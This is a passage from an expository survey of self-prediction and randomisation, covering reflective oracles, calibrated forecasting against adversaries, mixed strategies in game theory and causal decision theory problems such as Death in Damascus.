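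The same class gives an example of consistent self-prediction. Self-AIXI is an idealised agent that, instead of planning far ahead, chooses each action by combining a model of its surroundings with a forecast of what it will do later. Earlier results assumed that its self-model could represent its real policy, but gave no class for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the oracle-based class contains a Self-AIXI policy, which may randomise. They find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share one oracle, but consider it sensible for a single agent to use the same oracle for itself and its surroundings.

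### Guessing against an adversary

Reflective oracles produce correct probabilities for one action at a time. When an agent acts repeatedly, a forecaster can also be judged on its record. Suppose a predictor must guess a bit in each of T rounds against an adversary that knows its method. If the method is deterministic, the adversary can work out each guess and choose the other bit, so the predictor is wrong in all T rounds. A predictor that guesses by tossing a fair coin is wrong in T/2 rounds on average (Rakhlin and Li, 2015, *Mathematics of Machine Learning*), provided the adversary chooses each bit without seeing the toss.

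When the bits have a pattern, a randomised predictor can use it to do better than coin tossing. Sridharan credits the general result to the information theorist Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965. In this result, each possible sequence of T bits has a budget of mistakes, and changing one bit changes the budget by at most one. Some randomised predictor stays within budget on average, on every sequence, if and only if the budgets average at least T/2 across all possible sequences. The average can't be lower because any method makes T/2 mistakes on average against fair coin tosses.

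For example, with three rounds, the predictor could have a budget of 0.75 mistakes for each of the sequences 000 and 111 and 1.75 for each of the other six, which averages exactly 1.5. To stay within budget, it calculates the average budget of the sequences that would remain possible if the next bit were 1, and does the same for 0. It then guesses 1 with probability one half, plus half the amount by which the average for 0 exceeds the average for 1.

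In the first round the two average budgets are equal, so it tosses a coin. If the first bit is 1, the average budget is 1.25 after another 1 and 1.75 after a 0, so it guesses 1 with probability 0.75. After 11 it guesses 1 with certainty, and after 10 it tosses a coin again. The expected mistakes are 0.5 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.75 on 111 and 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75 on 110. Both totals equal their budgets, as do the totals for the remaining sequences.

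Over longer runs, a predictor of this kind makes at most about as many mistakes as the better of "always 0" and "always 1", plus a margin that grows with the square root of T. Randomizing alone doesn't guarantee this. Sridharan's slides include a predictor that guesses heads with probability equal to the share of heads so far. If 100 tails come first and then 200 heads, it makes about 110 mistakes on average, while always guessing heads would make 100. The gap grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

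### Calibration against a defiant agent

Forecasts are calibrated if their probabilities match observed frequencies, so that A happens about 70% of the time when the forecast is 70%. In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence. In Dawid's example, every round follows Bob's rule. The outcome is 1 exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, so every forecast is off by at least 1/2.

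Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra restored calibration in 1998 by randomising the forecasts. Foster and the game theorist Sergiu Hart later described a particularly simple method, which they call forecast hedging. The forecaster chooses from a grid of forecasts, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. For each forecast on the grid, it keeps a tally of the outcome minus the forecast, summed over the rounds when it used that forecast. A positive tally means the forecast has been too low, and a negative tally means it has been too high.

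The tally for 0 can't be negative and the tally for 1 can't be positive. By a stepwise version of the same intermediate value argument, either some forecast on the grid has a tally of zero, or a forecast with a positive tally sits directly below one with a negative tally. In the first case, the forecaster uses the forecast whose tally is zero. In the second, the forecaster picks at random between the two neighbours, with odds that balance their tallies.

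Suppose the tally is +3 for 0.49 and −1 for 0.50. The forecaster chooses 0.49 with probability 1/4 and 0.50 with probability 3/4. If the outcome is 1, the forecaster adds either 0.51 to the tally of +3, which makes the record worse, or 0.50 to the tally of −1, which makes it better. Weighting each change by its probability and by the size of the tally gives harm of 0.3825 and benefit of 0.375. If the outcome is 0, the harm is 0.375 and the benefit 0.3675. The net harm is 0.0075 whichever outcome the adversary chooses, and a finer grid would reduce it.

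But if the adversary sees the draw before choosing an outcome, it can pick 1 after 0.49 and 0 after 0.50. Both tallies then move away from zero, and the expected harm is 0.7575, about a hundred times as large. Dawid's example assumes such an adversary, but Foster and Vohra's theorem requires the adversary to choose without seeing the draw.

#### What deterministic forecasts can still do

Foster and Hart also studied leaky forecasts, which the adversary learns before it acts. A forecaster can still meet a weaker standard, smooth calibration, without randomising. This standard averages the errors over nearby forecasts, with weights that change gradually, instead of checking each exact forecast separately. Suppose a forecaster alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 for the probability that Bob does A, and Bob does A after every 0.49 and B after every 0.51. Each forecast is badly wrong when checked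 separately, but the average forecast is 0.50 and Bob does A half the time.

Smooth calibration protects only against gamblers whose bets change gradually with the forecast. A gambler who sees the exact forecasts could bet on A after every 0.49 and on B after every 0.51, and never lose.

In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves a result of this type for an idealised predictor that consults a reflective oracle and gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. Its forecasts are smoothly calibrated on every infinite sequence of bits, even one that an adversary generates by reacting to the forecasts. If infinitely many forecasts for Bob were below 0.45, A would follow each of them, and those forecasts would be too low by more than 0.55 on average, which would contradict the theorem. The same argument rules out infinitely many forecasts below any other level under 1/2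 and, with B in place of A, above any level over 1/2. The forecasts must therefore converge to 1/2, even though Bob never randomises.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses such methods to answer the practical objection to Grunberg and Modigliani. The forecaster doesn't need to know how people react, and their reactions may change abruptly as the forecast changes. It makes forecasts for n people in turn, updating its rule after each outcome. It then picks one of those n rules at random for each new person. Its forecasts pass any finite list of tests that are continuous in the forecast, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

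Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can pass every such test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, if the compliant partygoer responds to a forecast of 1/2 by tossing a coin, the forecast is correct but doesn't help predict which nights the guest will attend. A forecast of 1 would have led the guest to attend every time, and so would always have been correct. A self-consistent forecast can therefore be the least informative one available, which matters when forecasters can choose among several.

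### What must stay hidden

Cover's predictor and Foster and Vohra's forecaster both work even if the adversary knows their methods and exact odds, as long as it can't see the random draw before committing to its move. A pseudo-random generator gives no protection if the adversary knows its seed.

Similarly, when reflective oracles supply the randomness in a game, their answers to repeated calls must be independent. In matching pennies, a player could ask the oracle the same question that its opponent is about to ask. With independent answers, the player gets a fresh coin toss that matches the opponent's only half the time. If the oracle repeated its earlier answers, the player would learn the opponent's choice and win every round.

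The defiant program M is an exception because it sees the oracle's answer and always does the opposite. The oracle remains correct because its answer is a claim about M's probability of returning 1, which is 0.5 whichever answer M receives. In the version with a threshold of 0.3, the oracle accounts for the reversal by answering 1 with probability 0.7, so M returns 1 with the correct probability of 0.3.

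An agent that forecasts its own action has no such help. Suppose the mildly defiant agent with a self-consistent forecast of 0.6 spins a wheel that picks A 60% of the time. If it does what the wheel picks, its forecast is correct. But if it reads the result and does the opposite, it does A only 40% of the time, and its forecast is wrong. Bob has a worse problem. Suppose he tosses a coin and it lands on A. If he takes this as a forecast that he will do A, his rule requires him to do B. Once he notices he is about to do B, he must switch to A, and the cycle repeats.

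The coin helps only if something stops this second round of defiance. Bob could connect it to a device that acts before he can read the result, or he could limit his defiance to forecasts made before the toss. Drawing a single token from a language model works like the device, because the network has already calculated the probabilities when the decoder makes the draw. The model loses that protection if it writes a provisional choice in its reasoning, because it then reads that choice before it answers and can still change it.

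## Game theory: why a predictable player loses and a mixed one does not

Bob defies forecasts because he is a rebel. In a game, even a player who isn't one can have a reason to defy them, because an opponent who foresees a move can prepare for it.

In matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Row wins $1 from Column if the coins match, and Column wins $1 from Row if they differ. No pair of pure strategies is stable if each player can predict the other's choice. If both plan to choose heads, Column does better by switching to tails. Row then does better by switching to tails too, so Column switches back to heads, and Row follows.

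Suppose both players hear a forecast that Row will choose heads with probability q. If q is above 1/2 and Column believes it, Column's best reply is tails. Row can foresee this, so she chooses tails too. If q is below 1/2, the same reasoning leads her to choose heads. Her response function is therefore the same as Bob's, although she is trying to match Column rather than defy anyone. As with Bob, the only self-consistent forecast is q = 1/2, which requires her to toss a fair coin.

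In *Diagonalization*, Habryka makes the same argument about rock, paper, scissors. If A foresees that B will choose rock, A chooses paper. But if B foresees that, B chooses scissors, and A's forecast is wrong. The two players can't both predict each other perfectly and act on their predictions. Against an opponent who can predict everything, Habryka recommends minimax play, which means choosing the strategy that does best against the most damaging reply. One commenter on the post distinguishes this from erratic play, which means doing whatever the opponent seems not to expect. Erratic play can backfire against a very good predictor, who will have foreseen it too.

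### The minimax theorem

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. John von Neumann proved the central theorem about such games in 1928. As Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* states it, it covers any zero-sum game with two players and finitely many strategies. Let E(p, q) be Row's expected gain when Row uses the mixed strategy p and Column uses q. Then

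max over p of (min over q of E(p, q)) = min over q of (max over p of E(p, q)).

The left side is the most Row can guarantee herself on average, and the right side is the lowest limit Column can put on his average loss. Each player has a mixed strategy that achieves this amount, called the value of the game.

In matching pennies, if Row chooses heads with probability p, she wins 2p − 1 on average when Column chooses heads and 1 − 2p when he chooses tails. One of these is negative unless p = 1/2, when both are zero. Row can therefore guarantee herself an average of zero by tossing a fair coin, whereas with any pure strategy she could lose $1 every round. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, stress that the guarantee holds "even if each player's strategy is known to the other", so, as with Cover's predictor, Row can reveal her odds as long as she hides the result of the toss.

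Randomizing protects a player only if the probabilities are right, and the right probabilities are not always even. In a game that follows a pattern from Theorem of the Day, Alice and Bob each pick red or blue. If they pick the same colour, Bob pays Alice $4. If she picks red and he picks blue, she pays him $2, and if she picks blue and he picks red, she pays him $6. The game slightly favours Alice, although it looks fair because the payments in each direction add up to $8. If she picks red with probability 5/8, she wins 25 cents on average whatever Bob does: (5 × 4 − 3 × 6)/8 against red, and (3 × 4 − 5 × 2)/8 against blue. Bob can hold her to 25 cents by picking red with probability 3/8. But if Alice tosses a fair coin, Bob can pick red every time and win an average of $1 per round.

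John Nash extended part of this to games with more players and to games in which both sides can gain. He proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies. One proof uses Kakutani's theorem and maps each combination of strategies to the set of combinations in which every player responds optimally to the others' original strategies. If two actions are equally good for a player, any mixture of them is just as good, so these sets are convex. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so the graph of the mapping is closed. The theorem then guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set, and this is an equilibrium because every player is already responding optimally to the others. Players that use reflective oracles to model one another reach the same equilibria.

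### A game with uneven prizes

Foster tested language models on a version of matching pennies that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had used with people. One of Row's prizes, k, can vary but is always greater than 1. Each cell gives Row's payoff in dollars first and Column's second.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

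Row still wants to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right) and Column still wants to avoid a match, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. To find the mixed equilibrium, let p be the probability that Row plays Top and q the probability that Column plays Left.

Column mixes only if Left and Right give him the same expected payoff. His expected payoff is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p from Left and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from Right. These are equal when p = 1/2. Row mixes only if Top and Bottom give her the same expected payoff. Her expected payoff is kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q from Bottom. These are equal when kq = 1, so q = 1/k.

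Row therefore plays Top half the time whatever k is, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k. Only Column's behaviour depends on k, even though k is Row's prize, because each player's probability has to make the other player indifferent and so depends on the other player's payoffs. If k rises from 2 to 8, Top becomes much more tempting to Row, so Column has to play Left one time in eight instead of one in two to keep Row indifferent.

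Row gains little from the larger prize. Her expected payoff is 2 − 1/k, which rises only from $1.50 to $1.875 when k rises from 2 to 8, because at k = 8 she wins the large prize in only one round in sixteen. Playing Top more often doesn't help her if Column notices. If she plays Top 60% of the time, Right pays him $1.60 and Left pays him $1.40, so he always plays Right and her average falls to $1.40. In experiments, people and language models are still drawn to the larger prize.

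The same logic applies to random tax audits, one of Foster's examples of mixing outside the laboratory. Suppose a taxpayer gains $1,000 by evading tax if there is no audit and loses $9,000 if there is one. An audit rate of 10% makes evasion and honesty equally attractive. If the loss rises to $19,000, a rate of 5% is enough. In equilibrium, the taxpayer evades just often enough to make the tax office indifferent about auditing. If the office's costs and benefits don't include the fine, a larger fine therefore reduces the number of audits but doesn't change the rate of evasion.

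### The indifference puzzle

When k is 8 and Column plays his equilibrium strategy, Row expects $1.875 whether she chooses Top, Bottom or any mixture of the two. She has no reason to prefer flipping a fair coin to choosing Top. But if she chooses Top, and Column expects her to, he has no reason to mix either. So the equilibrium depends on both players using exact odds that neither has a reason of their own to use.

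One reason to randomise, which von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave in their 1944 book on game theory, is that it hides a player's choice. An opponent may study her habits, guess her reasoning or bribe her assistant. But if she chooses by tossing a coin, the opponent can't discover her choice before the coin lands, because she doesn't know it herself.

In matching pennies, Row has a reason to randomise if there is any chance that Column has learned her strategy. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that he has, and that otherwise he is equally likely to play heads or tails. On average, choosing heads for certain then costs her 10 cents, while tossing a fair coin costs her nothing. In *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Reny and Robson (2004) turn this into a general model of two-person games, in which each player has a private estimate of the probability that the opponent has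 found out their mixed strategy. Reny and Robson show that, except in unusual cases, an equilibrium of the original game is close to one in this model where almost every player has a strictly best strategy. The equilibrium mixture then reflects both a player's deliberate randomising and the opponent's uncertainty about which odds the player is using.

Concealment fully explains the odds only in zero-sum games. In the game with uneven prizes, a fair coin earns Row an average of $4.50 if Column plays Left but only $1.50 if he plays Right. If she wanted only to protect herself, she would play Top one time in eight, which earns her an average of $1.875 whichever he plays. She expects the same average in equilibrium, but this mix guarantees it. It isn't an equilibrium strategy, though, because if Column foresaw it, he would always play Left, and Row would then want to play Top for the $8. So concealing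 her choice gives Row a reason to mix, but not necessarily evenly.

### Purification: small private preferences

Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, explained how mixed strategies can arise without players deliberately randomizing. Real players' payoffs vary slightly with mood and circumstance, and opponents can't observe this. Each player does what is best given their exact payoffs, but to everyone else their choices look like a mixed strategy.

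For example, in the game with uneven prizes and k = 4, the equilibrium probabilities are 1/2 for Top and 1/4 for Left. Suppose that Row also has a private liking for Top, equally likely to be worth any amount from −10 to +10 cents, and that Column has a similar liking for Left. In the new equilibrium, Row plays Top whenever her liking for it is above about −0.5 cents, and Column plays Left whenever his liking for it is above about 5 cents. Each can tell which action is better, except in the rare case of an exact tie. But neither knows the other's liking, so Column should expect Top with probability 0.525, and Row should expect Left with probability 0.251. If the likings range only from −1 to +1 cent, these probabilities become 0.5025 and 0.2500.

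Harsanyi showed that in almost all games, players with such private variations can come as close as one likes to any mixed equilibrium as the variations shrink. Game theorists call this purification, because pure choices replace the mixed ones. It explains why a player would produce the right frequencies without trying to, since the position of the cutoff determines how often she makes each choice. The variations must still be private, because if Column could read Row's mood, he would know her choice.

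### Mixed strategies as beliefs

In the third answer, a player's mixed strategy describes what the other players believe she will do. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) trace this view to several earlier works, including Harsanyi's. Each player "chooses some definite action", so she doesn't have to randomize. If Row's equilibrium strategy gives Top a probability of 1/2, this means only that Column's credence in Top is 1/2, and Row may already know that she will play Top.

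"Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium" (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) proves that in a two-player game the players' beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, that both are rational, and what each believes about the other's action. If Column thinks that Row might play Top, then Top must be a best response to Row's beliefs, because Column knows those beliefs and knows that Row is rational. The same holds for every action that either player considers possible. In the game with k = 8, Column can be unsure between Top and Bottom only if both are best responses for Row, which requires Row to give Left a probability of exactly 1/8. With three or more players, the theorem needs stronger assumptions, partly because two players might otherwise hold different beliefs about a third.

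Aumann and Brandenburger begin by observing that if every player is rational and knows what the others will do, their actions form a Nash equilibrium. Since matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, two rational players of that game can't both know what the other will do. The belief interpretation keeps this part of the original argument but doesn't require the players to randomize.

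An equilibrium in beliefs also predicts less about behaviour. *Epistemic conditions for rationalizability* (Zambrano) proves that under the same conditions the players' actions are rationalizable, meaning that each player could defend their action with some chain of beliefs in which everyone is rational. In matching pennies, both heads and tails meet that standard, so the result doesn't imply that anyone plays heads half the time.

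Only von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer requires a player to choose at random, and so to be uncertain about her own choice until the coin lands. Harsanyi's players can predict their own choices perfectly once they know their moods, and Aumann and Brandenburger's can do so once they have decided. These self-predictions do no harm because the opponent doesn't have them. If the opponent can predict a player as well as the player can predict herself, her private moods and decisions no longer protect her, and she needs a source of chance that neither of them can predict.

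### Rational players who never learn to predict each other

It can be impossible for players to learn each other's strategies and so reach an equilibrium, even when they meet repeatedly. Dean Foster, who proved the calibration theorem with Vohra, and the economist Peyton Young show this in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001).

In their example, A and B play matching pennies every day. If both choose heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, B buys A a milkshake. If they choose differently, A buys B either a Coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize, and their tastes never change. Suppose at first that each cares only about today's prize.

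After ten days, A notices that B has been alternating between heads and tails and expects tails next, so A plans to play tails. But if B is a good predictor, B expects this and plays heads, making A's forecast wrong. For both to forecast well, at least one of them must randomise. Foster and Young count a forecast as good if it is close to the probabilities the opponent actually intends to use, even if it doesn't predict how the coin will land.

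A rational player randomises only when the two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs. Suppose that the first ten days lead B to believe that A will play heads with probability 0.127. B will then randomise only if

0.127 × (cost of buying a cone) + 0.873 × (value of chips) = 0.127 × (value of a coke) + 0.873 × (cost of buying a shake),

where the costs count as negative. B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, and only finitely many histories, and so finitely many forecasts, are possible by any given day. The probability that B's tastes satisfy one of these equations exactly is therefore zero. So B almost certainly plays a pure strategy every day, as does A, and each day at least one of them makes a bad forecast. The economist James Jordan had already used this argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future.

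Foster and Young's main contribution is a proof for players who care about the future and might settle into more elaborate patterns. Suppose both forecast well over a long stretch of rounds. Each can secure an expected payoff of about zero by tossing a fair coin, and neither can expect much more, because one player's gain is roughly the other's loss. If Row almost never played heads, Column would foresee this and could profit from it, so both must randomise throughout. They will do so only if they are indifferent between heads and tails, and Foster and Young show that this again has probability zero, although the equations are no longer linear.

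The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the actions. The payoffs are changed by small random amounts, which each player learns privately before the first round. The players are perfectly rational and learn about each other only by watching each other's actions. For almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that their strategies never settle close to equilibrium. This is true whatever they believe at the start and however they learn.

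This theorem and Harsanyi's argument both rely on small private differences in payoffs, but with opposite results. Harsanyi's equilibrium concerns one round, in which a forecast of 0.525 is correct for an opponent whose mood is unknown. In Foster and Young's game, the tastes are fixed, so each round reveals more about them. Even the players' best possible beliefs are wrong about almost every particular opponent, because they are accurate only on average over all the opponents the players might have faced.

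In fictitious play, a simple learning rule, each player assumes that the opponent will choose heads as often as in the past and plays the best response. In matching pennies, each player's long-run frequencies approach one half, so an outside observer might see nothing unusual. But when a player forecasts heads with probability near 1/2, the opponent is nearly always certain to play one side, so the forecasts match the long-run frequencies but not the opponent's strategy in individual rounds.

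The theorem's relevance to real players depends on how strictly it defines rationality. A player willing to lose a hundredth of a cent could toss a coin whenever the two actions were nearly equal, without being exactly indifferent between them. This is partly why the theorem is compatible with the result of Wyeth and colleagues, whose players know the game's payoffs and approach only an approximate equilibrium.

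### Games in which being predictable pays

Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate their observation about known actions with a coordination game. Rowena chooses C or D, and Colin chooses c or d. Both get 2 if they choose C and c, 1 if they choose D and d, and nothing otherwise. Both matching pairs are pure-strategy equilibria. If Rowena can foresee Colin's choice, she matches it, which benefits them both.

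The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses the first option with probability 1/3. If Colin expects C with probability p, c earns him 2p and d earns him 1 − p, which are equal when p = 1/3. But in this equilibrium the players fail to match four times in nine, and each gets 2/3 on average, less than in either pure equilibrium. Randomising protects neither player here, because neither would use a forecast to hurt the other.

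A forecast that both players hear and act on has the opposite effect here from the effect it has in matching pennies. If it gives C a probability above 1/3, Colin chooses c and Rowena chooses C. If the probability is below 1/3, they choose d and D. Rowena is therefore compliant, like the guest who goes to parties when expected to. Her case differs only in that the fragile forecast between the stable forecasts of 0 and 1 is 1/3 instead of 1/2.

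Players can predict each other correctly and still fail to coordinate on the better outcome. In Aumann and Brandenburger's example, Rowena knows that Colin will choose d, and Colin knows that she will choose D, so each makes the best reply to the other's choice and gets 1 instead of 2. Rowena doesn't know that Colin has predicted her correctly, because she thinks there is an even chance that he is unsure whether she will choose C or D.

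In some games, a player does better by being predictable to one person and unpredictable to another. In doubles tennis, the player at the net often signals behind their back whether they will cross to the other side after the serve. The server needs to know this to cover the half of the court the net player leaves. If the receiver also knew, they would hit the ball into that half before the server could get there.

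## Decision theory: choosing when your own choice is evidence

A player in a game usually knows more about her next move than her opponent does. Decision theorists have studied cases where she doesn't, because someone reliably predicted her choice before she began to think about it. In these cases, anything she learns about her choice is also evidence about what the predictor has done.

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, tell a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Somerset Maugham used a version in a 1934 play, but according to *Death in Damascus*, a note on the passage, the story is undoubtedly much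 older.

Gibbard and Harper then suppose that the man knows how Death works. Death fills in an appointment book weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and a person dies only if the book names the city he is in. If the man finds himself leaning toward Aleppo, this is evidence that the book names Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer. But if he then leans toward Damascus, Aleppo looks safer.

### Causal decision theory and ratifiability

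Nothing the man does now can change the book. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges each act only by what it would bring about, and ignores what it would be a sign of. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, gives David Lewis's version. The agent lists the situations it might be in, such as "Death is in Aleppo", and calculates the causal utility of each act A:

CU(A) = sum over all situations K of Cr(K) × U(A and K).

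Here Cr(K) is the agent's credence in K, and U(A and K) is the value of doing A when K holds. Evidential decision theory replaces Cr(K) with the agent's credence in K given that it does A.

Suppose that survival is worth 100 to the man, the trip to Aleppo is worth −10, and Death's predictions are perfect. If the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo is a, then his credence that Death will be there is also a. Going is then worth 100(1 − a) − 10 = 90 − 100a, and staying is worth 100a. If a is 0.2, going is worth 70 and staying 20. If a is 0.8, going is worth 10 and staying 80.

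An evidential theorist does not have this problem. Given that the man goes, he is certain to die and has paid for the trip, so going is worth −10. Given that he stays, he is also certain to die but has paid nothing, so staying is worth 0. He should therefore stay.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, came to doubt it because of Newcomb's problem, where the theory recommends taking only the closed box. In 1983 he proposed that agents should choose a ratifiable act, one that would still look best after they had decided on it. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1990) makes this precise. Let U(B | A) be the causal utility of B, calculated with the credences the agent would have if it were certain that it would do A. Then A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B.

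In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. An agent certain to take one box would expect to find $1,000,000 in it, and could get $1,001,000 by taking both. An agent certain to take both would expect $1,000, and would get nothing by leaving the second box. In Damascus, neither act is ratifiable:

| | Value of going to Aleppo | Value of staying in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| If he is certain to go | −10 | 100 |
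| If he is certain to stay | 90 | 0 |

Skyrms proves that this limits what the man can know about himself. Suppose he knows that he will choose the act with the highest causal utility once he has all his information, and also knows which act each possible piece of information would lead him to choose. If going to Aleppo is best given each piece of information that would lead him there, it is also best given that he goes. But given that he goes, Death is in Aleppo, and staying is better. The same argument rules out staying, so he can't know both things.

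If he doesn't know how he would break a tie, he can know that he will choose an act with the highest utility only if the two acts are tied. They are tied when 90 − 100a = 100a, so his credence a must be 0.45. With any other credence, one act would be strictly better, so he would know that he was going to do it, and it would then stop being better. So if he knows that he is rational, he has to forecast his own action with a probability.

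### Deliberation dynamics

Skyrms also described how an agent might arrive at such a credence. It starts with some credence in each of its possible acts and works out their utilities. It then becomes somewhat more confident that it will do the acts that are better than the status quo, the average utility of its options weighted by its current credences. This changes its beliefs about the world, so it works out the utilities again and repeats the process until its credences stop changing.

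Suppose the man raises his credence in going by 0.001 for every unit by which going beats staying. If he starts at 0.2, going is better by 50, so he moves to 0.25. The next values are 0.29 and 0.322, and each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.45. If he made each adjustment ten times as large, he would alternate between 0.2 and 0.7 forever. Forecasters of steeply defiant agents face the same oscillation, and small steps solve it for them too.

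The man doesn't want to defy anyone, but his response function has the same shape as Bob's. It is 1 for forecasts below 0.45 and 0 for forecasts above that. If the trip lowered his utility by 50 instead of 10, the jump would move to 0.25, and his credence in going would settle there.

Other predictors lead an agent to do what they predicted. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who gives a prize of 1 for the first act if he predicted it, and 2 for the second if he predicted that. An agent that starts with a credence of 0.9 that it will do the first act values that act at 0.9 and the second at 0.2. As it deliberates, it becomes certain that it will do the first act, so it gets 1. If its credence had started below 2/3, it would have become certain of the second act and got 2. Both acts are ratifiable, so the agent can't use ratifiability alone to choose between them.

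### Is the resting point a coin toss?

Arntzenius thinks that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting a decision. A causal theorist can violate this rule even without a supernatural predictor. In an example from the philosopher Andy Egan, Johnny can push a button that kills all psychopaths. He values this outcome at 10 if he survives and −100 if he dies. He gives himself a 1% chance of being a psychopath, so pushing is worth 8.9. But he also thinks that 90% of the people who would push are psychopaths. Deciding to push therefore raises his estimate that he is a psychopath to 90%, which lowers the value of pushing to −89, and he regrets the decision before he has acted on it.

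Johnny's deliberation settles when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, because pushing and not pushing then both have a utility of 0. Since he is certain that he isn't a psychopath if he refrains, this requires a credence of about 0.10 that he will push. Arntzenius uses Brouwer's theorem to show that a resting point always exists if there are finitely many acts and situations and the agent revises its credences continuously. If there are several, as with the nice demon, he adds that an ideally rational agent would be at a resting point with the highest utility.

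Game theorists would call 0.45 and 0.55 a mixed strategy. Arntzenius suggests that making a mixed decision just means having certain credences about your acts when you finish deliberating. He tentatively rejects the natural picture of the man spinning a wheel to choose, because people rarely have a chance device that can act for them. If the man did have one, he would face a different problem, with a separate option for every setting of the wheel. Like Arntzenius, Aumann and Brandenburger treat a mixed strategy as a belief, but one held by the other players.

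One objection is that a credence of 0.45 doesn't tell the man where to go. Arntzenius accepts that his theory evaluates credences in acts rather than the acts themselves, which he calls "odd, to say the least". James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, says the man should deliberate until his beliefs settle and may then go to either city, since both will look equally good. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, tentatively sides with Joyce and argues that in many such cases Arntzenius's proposal depends on miscalculating expected utilities.

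In a blog post called *Dicing with death*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that if deliberation can end in indecision, some other mechanism must determine which city the man ends up in. To the man, this mechanism will look like a chance process that picks each city with the probability he gives to ending up there.

The resting point may not be stable. Suppose the man always stays at home when he can't decide. His credence of 0.45 in going to Aleppo is then badly calibrated, because undecided people with his habit never go. If he noticed the habit, his credence in going would fall toward 0, Aleppo would look better, and he would no longer be undecided. The resting point is therefore stable only while he doesn't know how he breaks ties, as in Skyrms's proof.

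### Predictors who foresee the tie-break

Schwarz also considers a Death who can foresee how the man's indecision will end. At the resting point, going to either city is worth 45 to him, nearly half the value of survival, yet he is certain to die. A causal theorist can reply that the 45 is the value of each act given the man's uncertainty about where Death is, and that he needs it only to compare the two acts, not to forecast what he will get.

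A real coin would help him if Death couldn't foresee the result. Flipping a fair coin has an expected value of 45 wherever Death is waiting. If Death is in Damascus, the man has an even chance of reaching Aleppo alive, which is worth 90. If Death is in Aleppo, the man has an even chance of surviving at home, worth 100, and an even chance of a wasted journey, worth −10.

The best odds for the coin differ from the resting credence of 0.45, which makes the man indifferent between his own options. If the coin sent him to Aleppo with that probability, and Death knew the odds but not the result, Death would wait in Damascus, the more likely city. The man would then get 0.45 × 90 = 40.5 on average, less than with a fair coin, which makes Death's location irrelevant.

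Skyrms warns, however, that randomising could reduce the agent's payoff, or that a demon might foresee that the agent will randomise, or even foresee the result. If Death imposed a penalty of more than 45 for tossing a coin, the man would do better to stay at home and die. Arntzenius's view avoids this objection because being undecided doesn't involve tossing anything. But a predictor could reward or punish the undecided state itself, for example by paying people only if their final credences are not all 0 or 1. Arntzenius concedes that there may then be no resting point, because the predictor's response changes abruptly. He doubts that such a predictor is possible, since the laws of physics are plausibly continuous. A predictor could still impose a penalty that rises steeply but smoothly with indecision, and the resting point might then be a very bad state.

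#### Paying for the coin

Arif Ahmed's paper "Dicing with Death" uses the coin to argue against causal decision theory. The man can pay a small price to choose his city by flipping a coin that Death can't predict. With the numbers above and a price of 1, paying for the coin is worth 44. But the values of going and staying add up to 90 whatever the man believes about Death's location, so at least one of them is worth 45 or more. A causal theorist therefore never pays for the coin. People who pay survive half the time, while everyone who refuses dies. Ahmed concludes that paying is rational and that causal decision theory is wrong.

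Schwarz replies that the causal theorist's only stable state is to be exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin. Whether this state is good for the man depends on how he breaks the tie. If Death can't predict that either, it works like a free coin toss, and the man survives about half the time. If Death can predict it, the man dies because he wouldn't spend 1 on an even chance of living. In that case, a causal theorist has to say that the man chose rationally and that Death rewards irrational people, which is also the usual defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

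#### Rejecting the instability

Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argue that the man should not waver. Under their functional decision theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has also worked out. If the man's procedure had led him to Aleppo, Death would have been there. He therefore compares −10 for going with 0 for staying, and stays. Learning that he will stay gives him no reason to reconsider. He would also pay for Ahmed's coin, because 44 is better than 0.

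This theory needs a way to work out what would be true if a procedure gave a different output from the one it logically must give. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge this need for "logical counterfactuals". Nesov's proof-based agents, which prevent themselves from proving what they will do, are one attempt to address the same problem.

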